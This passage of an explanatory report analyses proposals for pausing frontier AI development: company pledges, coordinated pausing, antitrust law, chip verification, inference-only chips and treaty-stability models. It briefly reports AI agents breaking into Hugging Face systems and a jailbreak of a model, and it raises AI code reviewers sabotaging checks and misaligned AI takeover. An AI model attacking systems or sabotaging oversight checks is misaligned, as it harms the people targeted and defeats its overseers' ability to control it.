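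A company can evidently hold back for weeks without obvious damage to its business, but none of these episodes shows that it could stop for a year or that rivals would stop in response. Some less demanding measures did spread. When Anthropic promised in September to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI soon made the same promise. Admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a few months' lead, so this is only weak support for the hope that one company's pause would lead others to pause.

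### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic once promised to pause whether or not anyone else did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, required stronger safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic had committed to pause training if a model became too powerful for the company to make safe, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recalls. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* noted in May 2025 that such policies were voluntary, and that the company judged its own compliance and could change them at will.

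In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of its safety standards by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without fully keeping this promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy defined capability thresholds for the fourth level.

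Anthropic dropped its pause pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A comment on the LessWrong short story *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* quotes the remaining commitment, which requires Anthropic, if it is ahead, to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or it no longer has a lead.

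This matches the calculation above, in which a lone pause stops delaying the frontier once the leader has lost its lead. The rule is reasonable for a company that cares only about the direct effect of pausing. But it requires almost nothing of Anthropic in a close race, which is also when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

In its June statement on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic also made any slowdown depend on its rivals. Researchers at Fudan University judged that the public and the industry received the call less warmly than the company had hoped. According to advocates of a pause, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, said they would stop if everyone else did. Their paraphrase is too vague to count as a commitment by either company. It does not specify which rivals would have to agree, so nobody could tell whether China had to be included or when the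 companies would have to stop.

Tech Trenches called Anthropic's June position "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival will always refuse. This is a strong criticism of any promise that requires every competitor to join. Defenders of Anthropic's position can reply that a conditional promise makes agreement easier. A company that fears being overtaken can safely make such a promise, and each company that does so gives the others one less reason to refuse. These promises could provide the missing confidence in the assurance game described earlier, if people believed them, but they would not help in the prisoner's dilemma.

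The June statement would be more useful if it named the companies that had to join, the work that would stop, and the event that would start the pause. Without those details, Anthropic could always claim that its condition had not been met.

### A scheme for pausing together

A 2023 proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI supplies many of these details. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, describe five steps:

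1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as designing biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, and also stops developing and deploying similar models.
3. The other developers receive a notification and stop work on their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, while the others take corresponding precautions.
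5. Work resumes only when the models pass a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

All the developers would also stop publishing related research, so that nobody else could quickly build the same thing, and would restrict access to similar models already on sale. Most pause proposals would not affect existing models, but under this scheme people could lose a tool they were using because another company's model had failed a test.

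The July attack on Hugging Face shows how the third step could have helped. If Anthropic's auditors had noticed the first break-in by Anthropic's models, in April, and treated it as a failed test, OpenAI would have received a warning under the scheme before its agents attacked anyone.

Alaga and Schuett set out four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who is in charge.

| Version | Who tells the other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
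|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, by publishing test results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | A regulator | A regulator |

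The 2026 pauses most resemble the first version, which Alaga and Schuett like least. They find the mutual auditor especially promising because one organisation would apply the same tests to every developer and could see whether they had stopped. A developer could still pay the contractual fine and carry on. If several auditors used different tests, a company that was behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

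A pause required by law has the advantage that a company cannot end it by itself. The US government has already stopped one frontier model. In June 2026, the Trump administration insisted that Anthropic fix a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, before Claude Fable could come back online. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #173* that this was impossible because the same skills let a model write secure code and break insecure code. If no fix was possible, the government's condition was in effect a ban.

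The scheme's biggest gap is the danger threshold, which Alaga and Schuett leave for others to define. They want it high enough to make pauses rare and low enough to cover every dangerous model. Pachocki and Amodei were still looking for such a threshold three years later.

### The antitrust problem

A pausing agreement would be a contract between competitors to hold back their products, the kind of arrangement competition law exists to prevent. Alaga and Schuett report concerns that such an agreement would violate US and EU law, and that even a joint vote on when to resume work could cause legal problems.

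Good intentions are not a reliable defence under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court replied that such arguments were for Congress. European law covers agreements about technology as well as prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. An AI pause would be meant to protect the public, while the carmakers' agreement harmed it, but lawyers would still have to persuade a court that the difference mattered.

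Alaga and Schuett, who are not antitrust lawyers, suggest that each developer could sign a separate contract with an auditor or an industry body. This may reduce the antitrust risk, but American courts can treat several contracts with the same middleman as a single conspiracy, as they did when Apple arranged e-book prices with publishers. An antitrust exemption from Congress, which other industries have obtained, would be safer. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition among them.

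Antitrust law gives companies a good reason not to sign a pause agreement without government approval. It does not prevent any of them from pausing alone, hiring an auditor or supporting a law that would bind them all.

### Which payoff table fits?

The companies' refusal to stop alone does not show which game they are playing, because in both of the payoff tables given earlier, a developer does better by racing if its rival races. The games differ in what a developer would do if it were sure that its rivals had stopped, and no frontier company has ever been in that position.

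Axios calls the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, which is probably right about a general pause starting now. A company that trained alone for a year could take most of the market, and Meta's leaders have shown little sign of fearing the result. But the assurance game fits OpenAI and Anthropic better if the halt would come at a threshold that everyone considered dangerous. Both have accepted short delays without waiting for the other, and both have asked for limits that would apply to themselves. Anthropic's present policy also requires it to hold back a dangerous model while it is ahead, which would make little sense if it most wanted to race alone. This evidence is only moderately strong, because a company loses little from a short pause and can ask for a law without expecting to get it.

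Even an assurance game is difficult with several players. In the earlier table, a developer should pause if it is at least 50 per cent confident that its one rival will. Suppose it has four rivals, each decides independently, and a single defector is enough to spoil the pause. It would need to be about 84 per cent confident in each of them, since 0.84 to the fourth power is about one half. If just one of the four has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, promises from the others are not enough. The assurance game better describes the two companies that have held back most, but an agreement for the whole industry would need penalties strong enough to deter the company that still wants to race.

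## How could anyone check that training had stopped?

A penalty deters cheating only if the cheat expects to be caught. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a penalty of slightly more than 1 unit made pausing the better choice because it was certain to be imposed. If inspectors caught only one violation in five, the penalty would have to be more than 5 units to have the same effect. An agreement therefore needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are keeping it. States that distrust each other may refuse to sign without it.

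Most proposals focus on chips, because the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and hide. Frontier training is much harder to hide. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months and more than 100,000 chips, in a Texas data centre larger than Central Park. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that the chips also have to work closely together, because each must share its results with all the others before the next step of training can begin. Inference is easier to spread out, since one user's request does not usually depend on another's.

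### Few firms can make the chips

The supply of AI chips depends on a few companies, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of verification methods. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuits. One of these machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, and ASML itself depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors.

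Governments could count new chips at the few factories that make them, or in the worst case halt production. *How to Catch a GPU* says factories for frontier chips are currently too large and complex to build in secret. Fithian says China has come closest to making everything at home but still needs foreign components.

The Netherlands already requires permits to export EUV machines, and PauseAI says the machines have remote kill switches, intended mainly for use if Taiwan is invaded. Using the switches would stop the supply of new chips but not affect those already sold. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that tracking new chips is much easier than finding old ones.

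### A draft agreement and its numbers

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, while people kept using existing AI. The rules for a training run would depend on its total compute.

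| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The coalition must approve and monitor the run |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, 16 chips perform

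16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

They would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in about five years. The table applies the same assumptions to larger runs. The GPT-4 figure is the illustrative one from the first section. The last row is calculated as if Astra's chips were H100s running for five months, which probably understates its compute because newer chips are faster.

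| Training run | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring threshold | 10²² | 18 days | 10 |
| Ceiling | 10²⁴ | 5 years | 960 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 20 years | 3,900 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 99 years | 19,000 |
| 100,000 H100s for five months | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2,500 years | 480,000 |

The 16-chip cap would therefore make it hard to train above the ceiling but would do little to stop runs above the monitoring threshold. A laboratory with 16 unmonitored chips could pass that threshold, 10²² FLOP, in under three weeks, and the coalition would have to rely on the laboratory to ask for approval. The cap would also weaken if developers learned to train one model across many small sites, so the institute would consider restricting research on decentralised training.

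The ceiling is low enough to prohibit anyone from training another DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, though people could keep using the original. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods keep letting developers do more with the same compute. The parties could change both thresholds later.

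### Finding the chips and gathering them

The coalition would first have to find the chips that people already own. Under the draft, it would combine sales records, compulsory reports from owners, monitoring of power use, whistleblowers, intelligence work and short-notice inspections. Fithian expects business records to reveal most of the chips, since a company that buys $10 million of computers reports the purchase to the tax authorities to claim a deduction. That is convincing for companies but less so for a government's secret programme, which would have no deduction to claim.

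Even a very good census could miss a dangerous number of chips. If the world had 10 million H100-equivalents and the coalition found 99 per cent of them, the missing 100,000 would be about as many chips as Astra needed. They would matter a great deal if one state had hidden them together, but little if thousands of small owners had forgotten to register them.

Investigators have a fair chance of noticing a hidden site with 100,000 chips, because it would use a lot of electricity, but almost no chance of noticing one with 16. *The diffusion rule is retired but AI remains in geopolitical crosshairs*, by the law firm Steptoe, puts the power needed for 320,000 H100-equivalent chips at a maximum of 0.2 gigawatts, or roughly 600 watts a chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would draw about 60 megawatts, as much as some 50,000 American homes, while 16 chips would draw about 10 kilowatts, as much as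 a few electric ovens.

Owners would have to move any larger group of chips to a declared data centre, where inspectors could watch many at once. New chips would go there from the factory. If none were diverted on the way, the number of chips available to secret sites would stop growing and the search for them would become easier. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that smuggling gets easier as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, but that tracking does not suddenly fail at any particular number. *Is a pause enforceable*, a summary of the same work, says that other policies might fail suddenly at some number.

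The coalition has to discover a secret project while the other parties still have time to respond, but it does not have to prevent every violation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines this timing requirement.

### What are the declared chips doing?

In a declared data centre, inspectors would have to tell permitted inference from forbidden training. Researchers are testing whether power use and other measurements from a chip can distinguish the two. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses five-second recordings of an Nvidia H200's power use during training, inference and work unrelated to AI. In 680 of the 1,610 recordings, the experimenters tried to disguise what the chip was doing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents a program that looks for training in telemetry, the readings that chips report about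 their own operation. A method that works on short recordings from one chip might not work in a data centre with 100,000 chips.

The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less useful. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks. A data centre could therefore report that it was doing mostly inference and still be making a model more capable. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues, for a similar reason, that inspectors could not rely on overall figures such as a model's training compute or the share of computing spent on training.

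*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets out a way to check the computations themselves:

1. Devices called network taps copy the data that passes between machines.
2. A simple device that inspectors trust stores a cryptographic fingerprint of each record, so that the owner cannot change the record later without anyone noticing.
3. Inspectors choose some of the records at random and repeat those computations on machines with no outside connection, which protects the company's secrets.
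4. They compare the results with the records. A mismatch suggests that the chips were doing something else.

Random checks can be very effective at detecting false records, even with few samples. If 1 per cent of the records are false, a single check has a 0.99 chance of missing them, and the chance that 500 checks all miss them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. This assumes that every false record fails when inspectors repeat the recorded computation and that the taps capture everything, both of which are difficult to ensure. The system would also use physical monitoring and wipe the chips' memory to make hidden work harder, but *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* identifies no prototype good enough to give confidence that checks on inference would substantially slow covert training.

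Scher and colleagues would therefore begin with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips would come later and allow more kinds of work with fewer visits from inspectors.

### Chips that cannot train

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a different solution in a working paper. Their "hardwired pause" would end production of chips that can train frontier models and replace them with inference-only chips, which run existing models. The economist Barry Eichengreen and the philosopher Wesley Holliday worked on the proposal with Fithian.

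The proposal would change the world's stock of chips gradually:

1. The United States and China agree to pause, and factories stop making training-capable chips.
2. Governments register the existing training-capable chips and check that owners are not using them for training.
3. Factories start to make inference-only chips, which could accept only models that have passed safety standards.
4. As the new chips become available, owners give up the old ones.

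Holliday says inference-only chips would restrict some operations needed for training and specialise in those needed for inference. They might still do a little training, but too inefficiently to produce a new frontier model. The authors think the pause could last about ten years, or longer if training methods do not improve too quickly. Governments could keep some training-capable chips for open research in what the article in Mint calls "internationally governed scientific preserves".

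The simplest kind of inference-only chip has a model built into it. Taalas, a chip company, already sells one. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes how Taalas fixes a model's weights permanently in the transistors. It gives the chip's speed as about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times that of a general AI chip. ForkLog reports that the first product, the HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and that changing the model means replacing the chip. The HC1 does accept a small set of additional weights that adjust the model's behaviour. Someone would have to train those weights on other hardware, but the owner of an inference-only chip that accepted them could still run a somewhat improved model.

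Few customers want a chip whose model will be out of date within months. A pause on new models would remove that disadvantage, giving chip companies a commercial reason to make hardwired chips. The hardwired pause would also reduce the overhang described earlier, because developers would not be stockpiling training chips. It would be most dangerous at the beginning, when the old chips still ran most of the world's AI. Fithian says the tools for checking those chips will take time to become reliable, but he is reassured because, for cheating to matter, a state would have to divert an enormous number of chips for months while everyone believed they were being used for something else. He adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

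Other designs would let chips train models but limit how they do it. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) describes chips that could enforce a limit on the total FLOP in a training run, under rules that several countries set and update together. Such a mechanism has to identify which chips are working on the same model, because each chip does only a tiny part of a frontier run. Another design would restrict the connections between chips so that large groups cannot exchange results fast enough to train a model together.

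Chips could also be made to need permission to run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting many small locks inside each chip. Each lock generates a random number, and the circuit behind it works only after receiving a licence for that number with a valid digital signature. The number changes, so an old licence can't be reused. If the licensing authority stopped issuing licences, the chips would stop working when their current licences ran out.

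The advantage of inference-only chips is that nobody can restore their ability to train by stealing a key or changing a rule. Licensed chips are more flexible, since an authority could permit safety research during the pause and ordinary training afterwards, but whoever held the keys would have great power over the world's computing. Related mechanisms are already widely used. The think tank CNAS (2024) points out that iPhones use one to block unauthorised applications, and that Google uses another to check remotely that its data-centre chips are intact. Those mechanisms protect a product from outsiders, whereas a pause would need chips that withstand tampering by their owner, which might be a government with a laboratory for taking them apart. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which grew out of an expert workshop, lists possible attacks and open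 research questions for each mechanism it covers.

### What chip counting would miss

Researchers could keep finding better algorithms after large training runs had stopped. If better methods halved the compute needed each year, as in the earlier illustration, after ten years a training run of 10²² FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁵ today. The draft agreement would let anyone carry out that run without approval. The institute therefore proposes restricting research as well as training.

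*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how governments could check compliance with such restrictions. It cites a study of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models of 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Eight is half the number of chips the draft would leave unmonitored, and 10²¹ FLOP is a tenth of its monitoring threshold. Eight H100s could do that much computation in under four days. Scher considers groups of chips this small effectively undetectable.

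Scher also argues that banned research would be less productive than those numbers suggest. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in larger models, so researchers need more chips to find out which ones work. Probably only tens of thousands of people, at most, can advance the frontier. If governments made the work a crime, companies and investors would mostly abandon it. Scher guesses that the total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. Even at 10 per cent, ten years of secret research would equal about one year of today's.

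His paper lists 28 mechanisms in four groups.

| What the mechanisms are for | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence work, interviews, search warrants |
| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans |
| Checking how declared chips are used | 5 | Review of training methods and data, monitoring of requests to AI models |
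| Preventing the spread of dangerous tools | 3 | Keeping AI that can do AI research from being developed or copied |

Several ways of checking have precedents in other fields. The US financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice. No state has ever done so, and a right to inspect is of little use if governments are reluctant to use it.

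The listed mechanisms work best on well-known organisations. OpenAI could admit auditors and submit its code for review, and with thousands of employees it would struggle to keep a forbidden project secret. Finding a little-known state project would depend on ordinary espionage, which can fail. Scher admits that some of the mechanisms are not ready and others may prove undesirable. An AI that reviews code, for instance, could be fooled or could try to sabotage the checks. Software that monitors researchers' computers would also strengthen the surveillance objection described earlier.

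He doesn't say which research to forbid, and deciding that may be harder than catching people who do it. A method that makes training cheaper also makes safety experiments cheaper. *Agreements Have a Clock* outlines Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal that would instead make research transparent and allow training only in audited data centres. With transparency, nobody has to separate good research from bad, but everyone gets access to every improvement.

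Training after a model's first release creates another gap. Suppose a company gives a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP another 5 × 10²¹ FLOP of reinforcement learning. If the rules counted only the new training, it would fall below the monitoring threshold. If they counted the total, any further training of that model would break the ceiling, including training to make it safer. An agreement has to specify whether earlier training counts and what exceptions it allows.

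Inference can also substitute for training. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴, the institute's ceiling, if it reasons for longer or tries repeatedly. The paper also finds that existing rules based on training compute, including those in the European Union's AI Act, impose no duties on inference.

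Automated research is probably the most serious activity that a check for training would miss, because AI agents are doing inference when they design experiments or invent algorithms. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) therefore includes limits on inference among the powers that authorities may need, and makes them the priority if developers have already trained a dangerous system. Inspectors could look for forbidden research in what people ask AI models to do. Scher thinks monitoring AI would meet fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but copies of a small model running on home computers would be very hard to find.

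Holliday points out that inference-only chips would prevent an AI from training its own successor, but an approved model could still work out how to train one cheaply later. A hardwired pause would therefore be safest if regulators refused to approve models that were good at AI research. By late 2026, that might exclude the best existing models, which the companies already use for AI research.

### What inspectors could use now

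| Part of the system | Exists today | Still a design |
|---|---|---|
| Control of chip production | Dutch export permits; very few suppliers | International monitoring of every factory |
| Chip census | Sales and tax records | A worldwide register and a search for missing chips |
| Checks on chip use | Human inspection; experiments with power readings and telemetry | Recording and repeating computations in working data centres |
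| Limits inside chips | Security mechanisms in phones and data centres; chips containing one small model | Licensed chips, FLOP limits, and inference-only chips for frontier models |
| Checks on research | Whistleblower rewards, resident inspectors in other industries, AI tools for code review | An agreed list of forbidden research, with international inspectors |

Most of the unfinished parts of verification would let companies keep their secrets or continue some work while stopping the rest. Governments willing to give up both could begin sooner. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the frontier companies and read their internal messages and work logs. This needs no new technology, but the companies have already limited access for evaluators they invited,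 to protect intellectual property, and would be far more reluctant to admit a rival state's officials. The plan would also leave the search for undeclared sites to intelligence agencies.

The simplest rule comes from the AI Futures Project, which suggests that during a temporary pause companies could be required to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. Inspectors would then look for any use of chips that did not serve a customer, without having to judge what the work was for. The rule would stop the companies' internal automated research and safety research as well as training. Allowing safety research would make better use of the pause, but each exemption would make the pause harder to verify, because inspectors would have to tell another kind of permitted work apart from the forbidden kind.

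## How long could an agreement hold, and what would make states keep it?

An agreement between rival states is stable only while each can detect cheating and respond before the cheat gains a decisive advantage. To respond, a state has to accept the evidence, then restart its own programme or impose some other penalty. Inspectors who need ten months to find a secret project are fast enough if the project takes a year to produce a decisive advantage, but too slow if it takes eight months.

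In November 2026 the economist Li Gan quantified this condition in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In his model, the time available for a response shrinks during a pause even if both sides comply.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

Gan models two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The model covers the range from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which the leader would cross in 18 months at full speed. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader's methods. Copying closes about 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and, at the start, accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress.

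If the leader halted and the follower continued, the follower would catch up after 12 months, twice its original lag. Copying slows as the gap closes, so the follower has to close the last part through its own research, which is much slower.

If both countries pause, the gap in capability stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating two years into the pause can therefore do its own research four times as fast as on the first day, though it copies no faster, and its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74.

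The model then considers whether the two governments would pay for enough inspection to deter cheating. Each gets 2.5 units if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that cheats without a timely response gets 3.2, and one that waits while its rival cheats gets 0.6. If inspectors find the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both get 1. When the chance of timely detection is *P*, cheating is worth

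3.2 × (1 − *P*) + 1 × *P* = 3.2 − 2.2*P*.

Complying is at least as good as not complying if *P* is at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 per cent. Findings arrive at random, at an average rate of *m* a month, so the chance of at least one within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For that chance to reach 32 per cent, *m* must be at least 0.383 ÷ *w*.

Inspection lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. An *m* within that limit can deter cheating only if *w* is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9.

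| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

In month 24 inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would do better by racing, which pays 1.

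### How firm is the date?

Gan says that the values he gives to survival and control are not based on evidence, and that his dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. Changing one assumption at a time changes the date substantially.

| Assumption changed | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never holds |
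| Restarting takes two months instead of none | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and does not copy | Never holds |
| The leader would win 60 per cent of the control at stake in a race, instead of half | 2.9 |
| The 18-month stretch takes 36 months | 19.1 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |

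The model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader, even briefly, is decisive, and this assumption matters at least as much. But with Gan's numbers, if the follower cheated from the first day of a 36-month pause, the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. Cheating would then be pointless unless the follower could use its temporary lead for something, such as a cyberattack.

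Gan's agreement also sets a low standard for deterrence. A 32 per cent chance of detection makes cheating unattractive on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10 per cent would take six times as much inspection and cost more than three times what each country gains from cooperating. A government that feared even one successful breakout would therefore find the agreement inadequate from the start.

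The conclusion that the window shrinks is much more reliable than the date, because it follows from the growth in computing power. According to the model's equations, if the follower's research capacity stopped growing, catch-up time would be somewhat longer than 12 months and would stay the same throughout the pause. A pause that also froze the stock of chips would therefore keep the window from shrinking, unless methods kept improving. If better methods halved the compute needed each year, as in the earlier illustration, the effect would be like doubling the chips every year, and the window would shrink at roughly half Gan's rate.

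Other terms, such as cheaper inspection and matched safety research, can only prolong the agreement. Negotiators could also set stricter deadlines for detection as the pause goes on or schedule an earlier restart. This limit matters for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's example holds.

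### Breakout time, and why other estimates are longer

Some supporters of a pause would first decide how much warning they need before anyone could build dangerous AI, then stop development at a level that provides it. In September 2026 one of them borrowed the idea of breakout time from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year from having enough material for a bomb. For AI, breakout time would be how long a skilled and well-funded team needs to get from the permitted level to a dangerous one. That supporter proposed aiming for two or three years, so that the true figure would be at least one year even if the estimate were badly wrong.

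Pausing at a lower level gives more warning because a cheat has further to go and starts with weaker AI to help with the research. Gan's model shows how much the weaker AI can matter. At full speed, the first half of his scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three, so a pause at the bottom would leave about 18 months of warning and a pause halfway up about three. Negotiators could partly make up for a higher level by allowing fewer chips.

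The drawback is that AI may already have passed a low enough level. The September proposal raises the option of destroying the weights of the strongest existing models, which most other proposals would leave in use. Even that could not lower the starting point below the best open-weight models, which anyone may have copied. Politics can also end an agreement, as happened with the Iran deal. The United States left it in May 2018, little more than two years after it took effect, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying.

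The supporters of the hardwired pause expect about ten years, much longer than Gan, mainly because they would replace the chips.

| Estimate | What happens to computing power | What the time measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gan: 18.9 months | Keeps growing during the pause | How long both states would pay for enough inspection to deter cheating |
| Breakout time: two to three years | Limited, with lower limits if methods improve | Warning before a cheat reaches dangerous AI |
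| Hardwired pause: about ten years | Chips that can train frontier models gradually disappear | How long the pause could last before better methods undermine it |

These numbers are compatible. A pause that lets the stock of training-capable chips double every six months could fail within two years, while one that removes those chips might last much longer. But the hardwired pause would begin with the old chips still in place, so the two states would first have to get through a riskier period like the one Gan models.

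### Would restraint serve both countries?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is against a state's own interest, even if that state is likely to win. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual racing is worth 2 to each state, mutual restraint 3, racing alone 4 and holding back alone 0. They then lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1, because haste makes it more likely that misaligned AI takes over, that a small group misuses AI to seize power, or that a state afraid of losing starts a preventive war. Safety research would reduce only some of these risks.

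They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, which makes it worth no more than mutual restraint. A small lead might not let the winner dominate anyone, since rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres.

Even so, racing is still slightly better unless a state is certain that its rival will hold back. If the state thinks this will happen with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*). A reliable penalty of just over 1 − *p* would now be enough to make restraint the better choice. A state that was 80 per cent confident would need to face a penalty of just over 0.2, compared with more than 1 in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore rely heavily on verification and enforcement, and on the claim that a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. They think threats to sabotage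 a rival's AI projects could also slow a race, but only temporarily and at some risk of escalation to nuclear war.

Gan's simulations also support joint restraint, though they start from a very high estimate of the danger. The chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, 27 per cent after a joint 12-month pause and 7 per cent after a joint 24-month pause. If only the leader pauses for 12 months, the chance is 29 per cent, almost as low as after a joint 12-month pause, but the leader loses its entire lead. These figures depend on the assumption that the first country to reach the top of the scale somehow ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the risk after a joint 24-month pause is 79 per cent, because the follower's own development still lies ahead.

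Domestic rules could backfire in Gan's model if the rival keeps racing. Making researchers use an older AI model, a rule similar in kind to Amodei's proposed waiting period, raises the global risk from 80 to 87 per cent because the leader spends longer at the dangerous end of the scale while the follower catches up. Gan's numbers are too speculative to settle whether Amodei's rule is wise, but they give its supporters a reason to want China to adopt a similar one.

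Supporters of an agreement also point to the Cold War. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* compares an AI slowdown to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) and claims that the Soviet Union preferred to accept a freeze that locked in a small American lead rather than continue a race it might lose badly. By the same logic, China would give up little by accepting a slowdown while it was behind.

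The 1972 SALT agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years, and the Soviet Union had more of them. The United States was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile, which the agreement did not limit, and both countries went on to add thousands of warheads. SALT is good evidence that bitter rivals can accept a limit that each can check, in that case largely by satellite. It also suggests that they will compete in whatever the agreement leaves out, so an AI agreement that limited chips would encourage states to compete on algorithms.

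Gan's model gives a reason to doubt that a lagging China would be an easy partner. An agreement that preserved the existing balance would keep China in its weaker position, so the weaker China expected to be in a race, the less it would gain by complying and the more tempted it would be to cheat. This is why the agreement in his example lasts only 2.9 months if the leader would win 60 per cent of the control at stake. Negotiators might have to offer China something in return, such as access to approved chips or a share in the benefits of safe AI.

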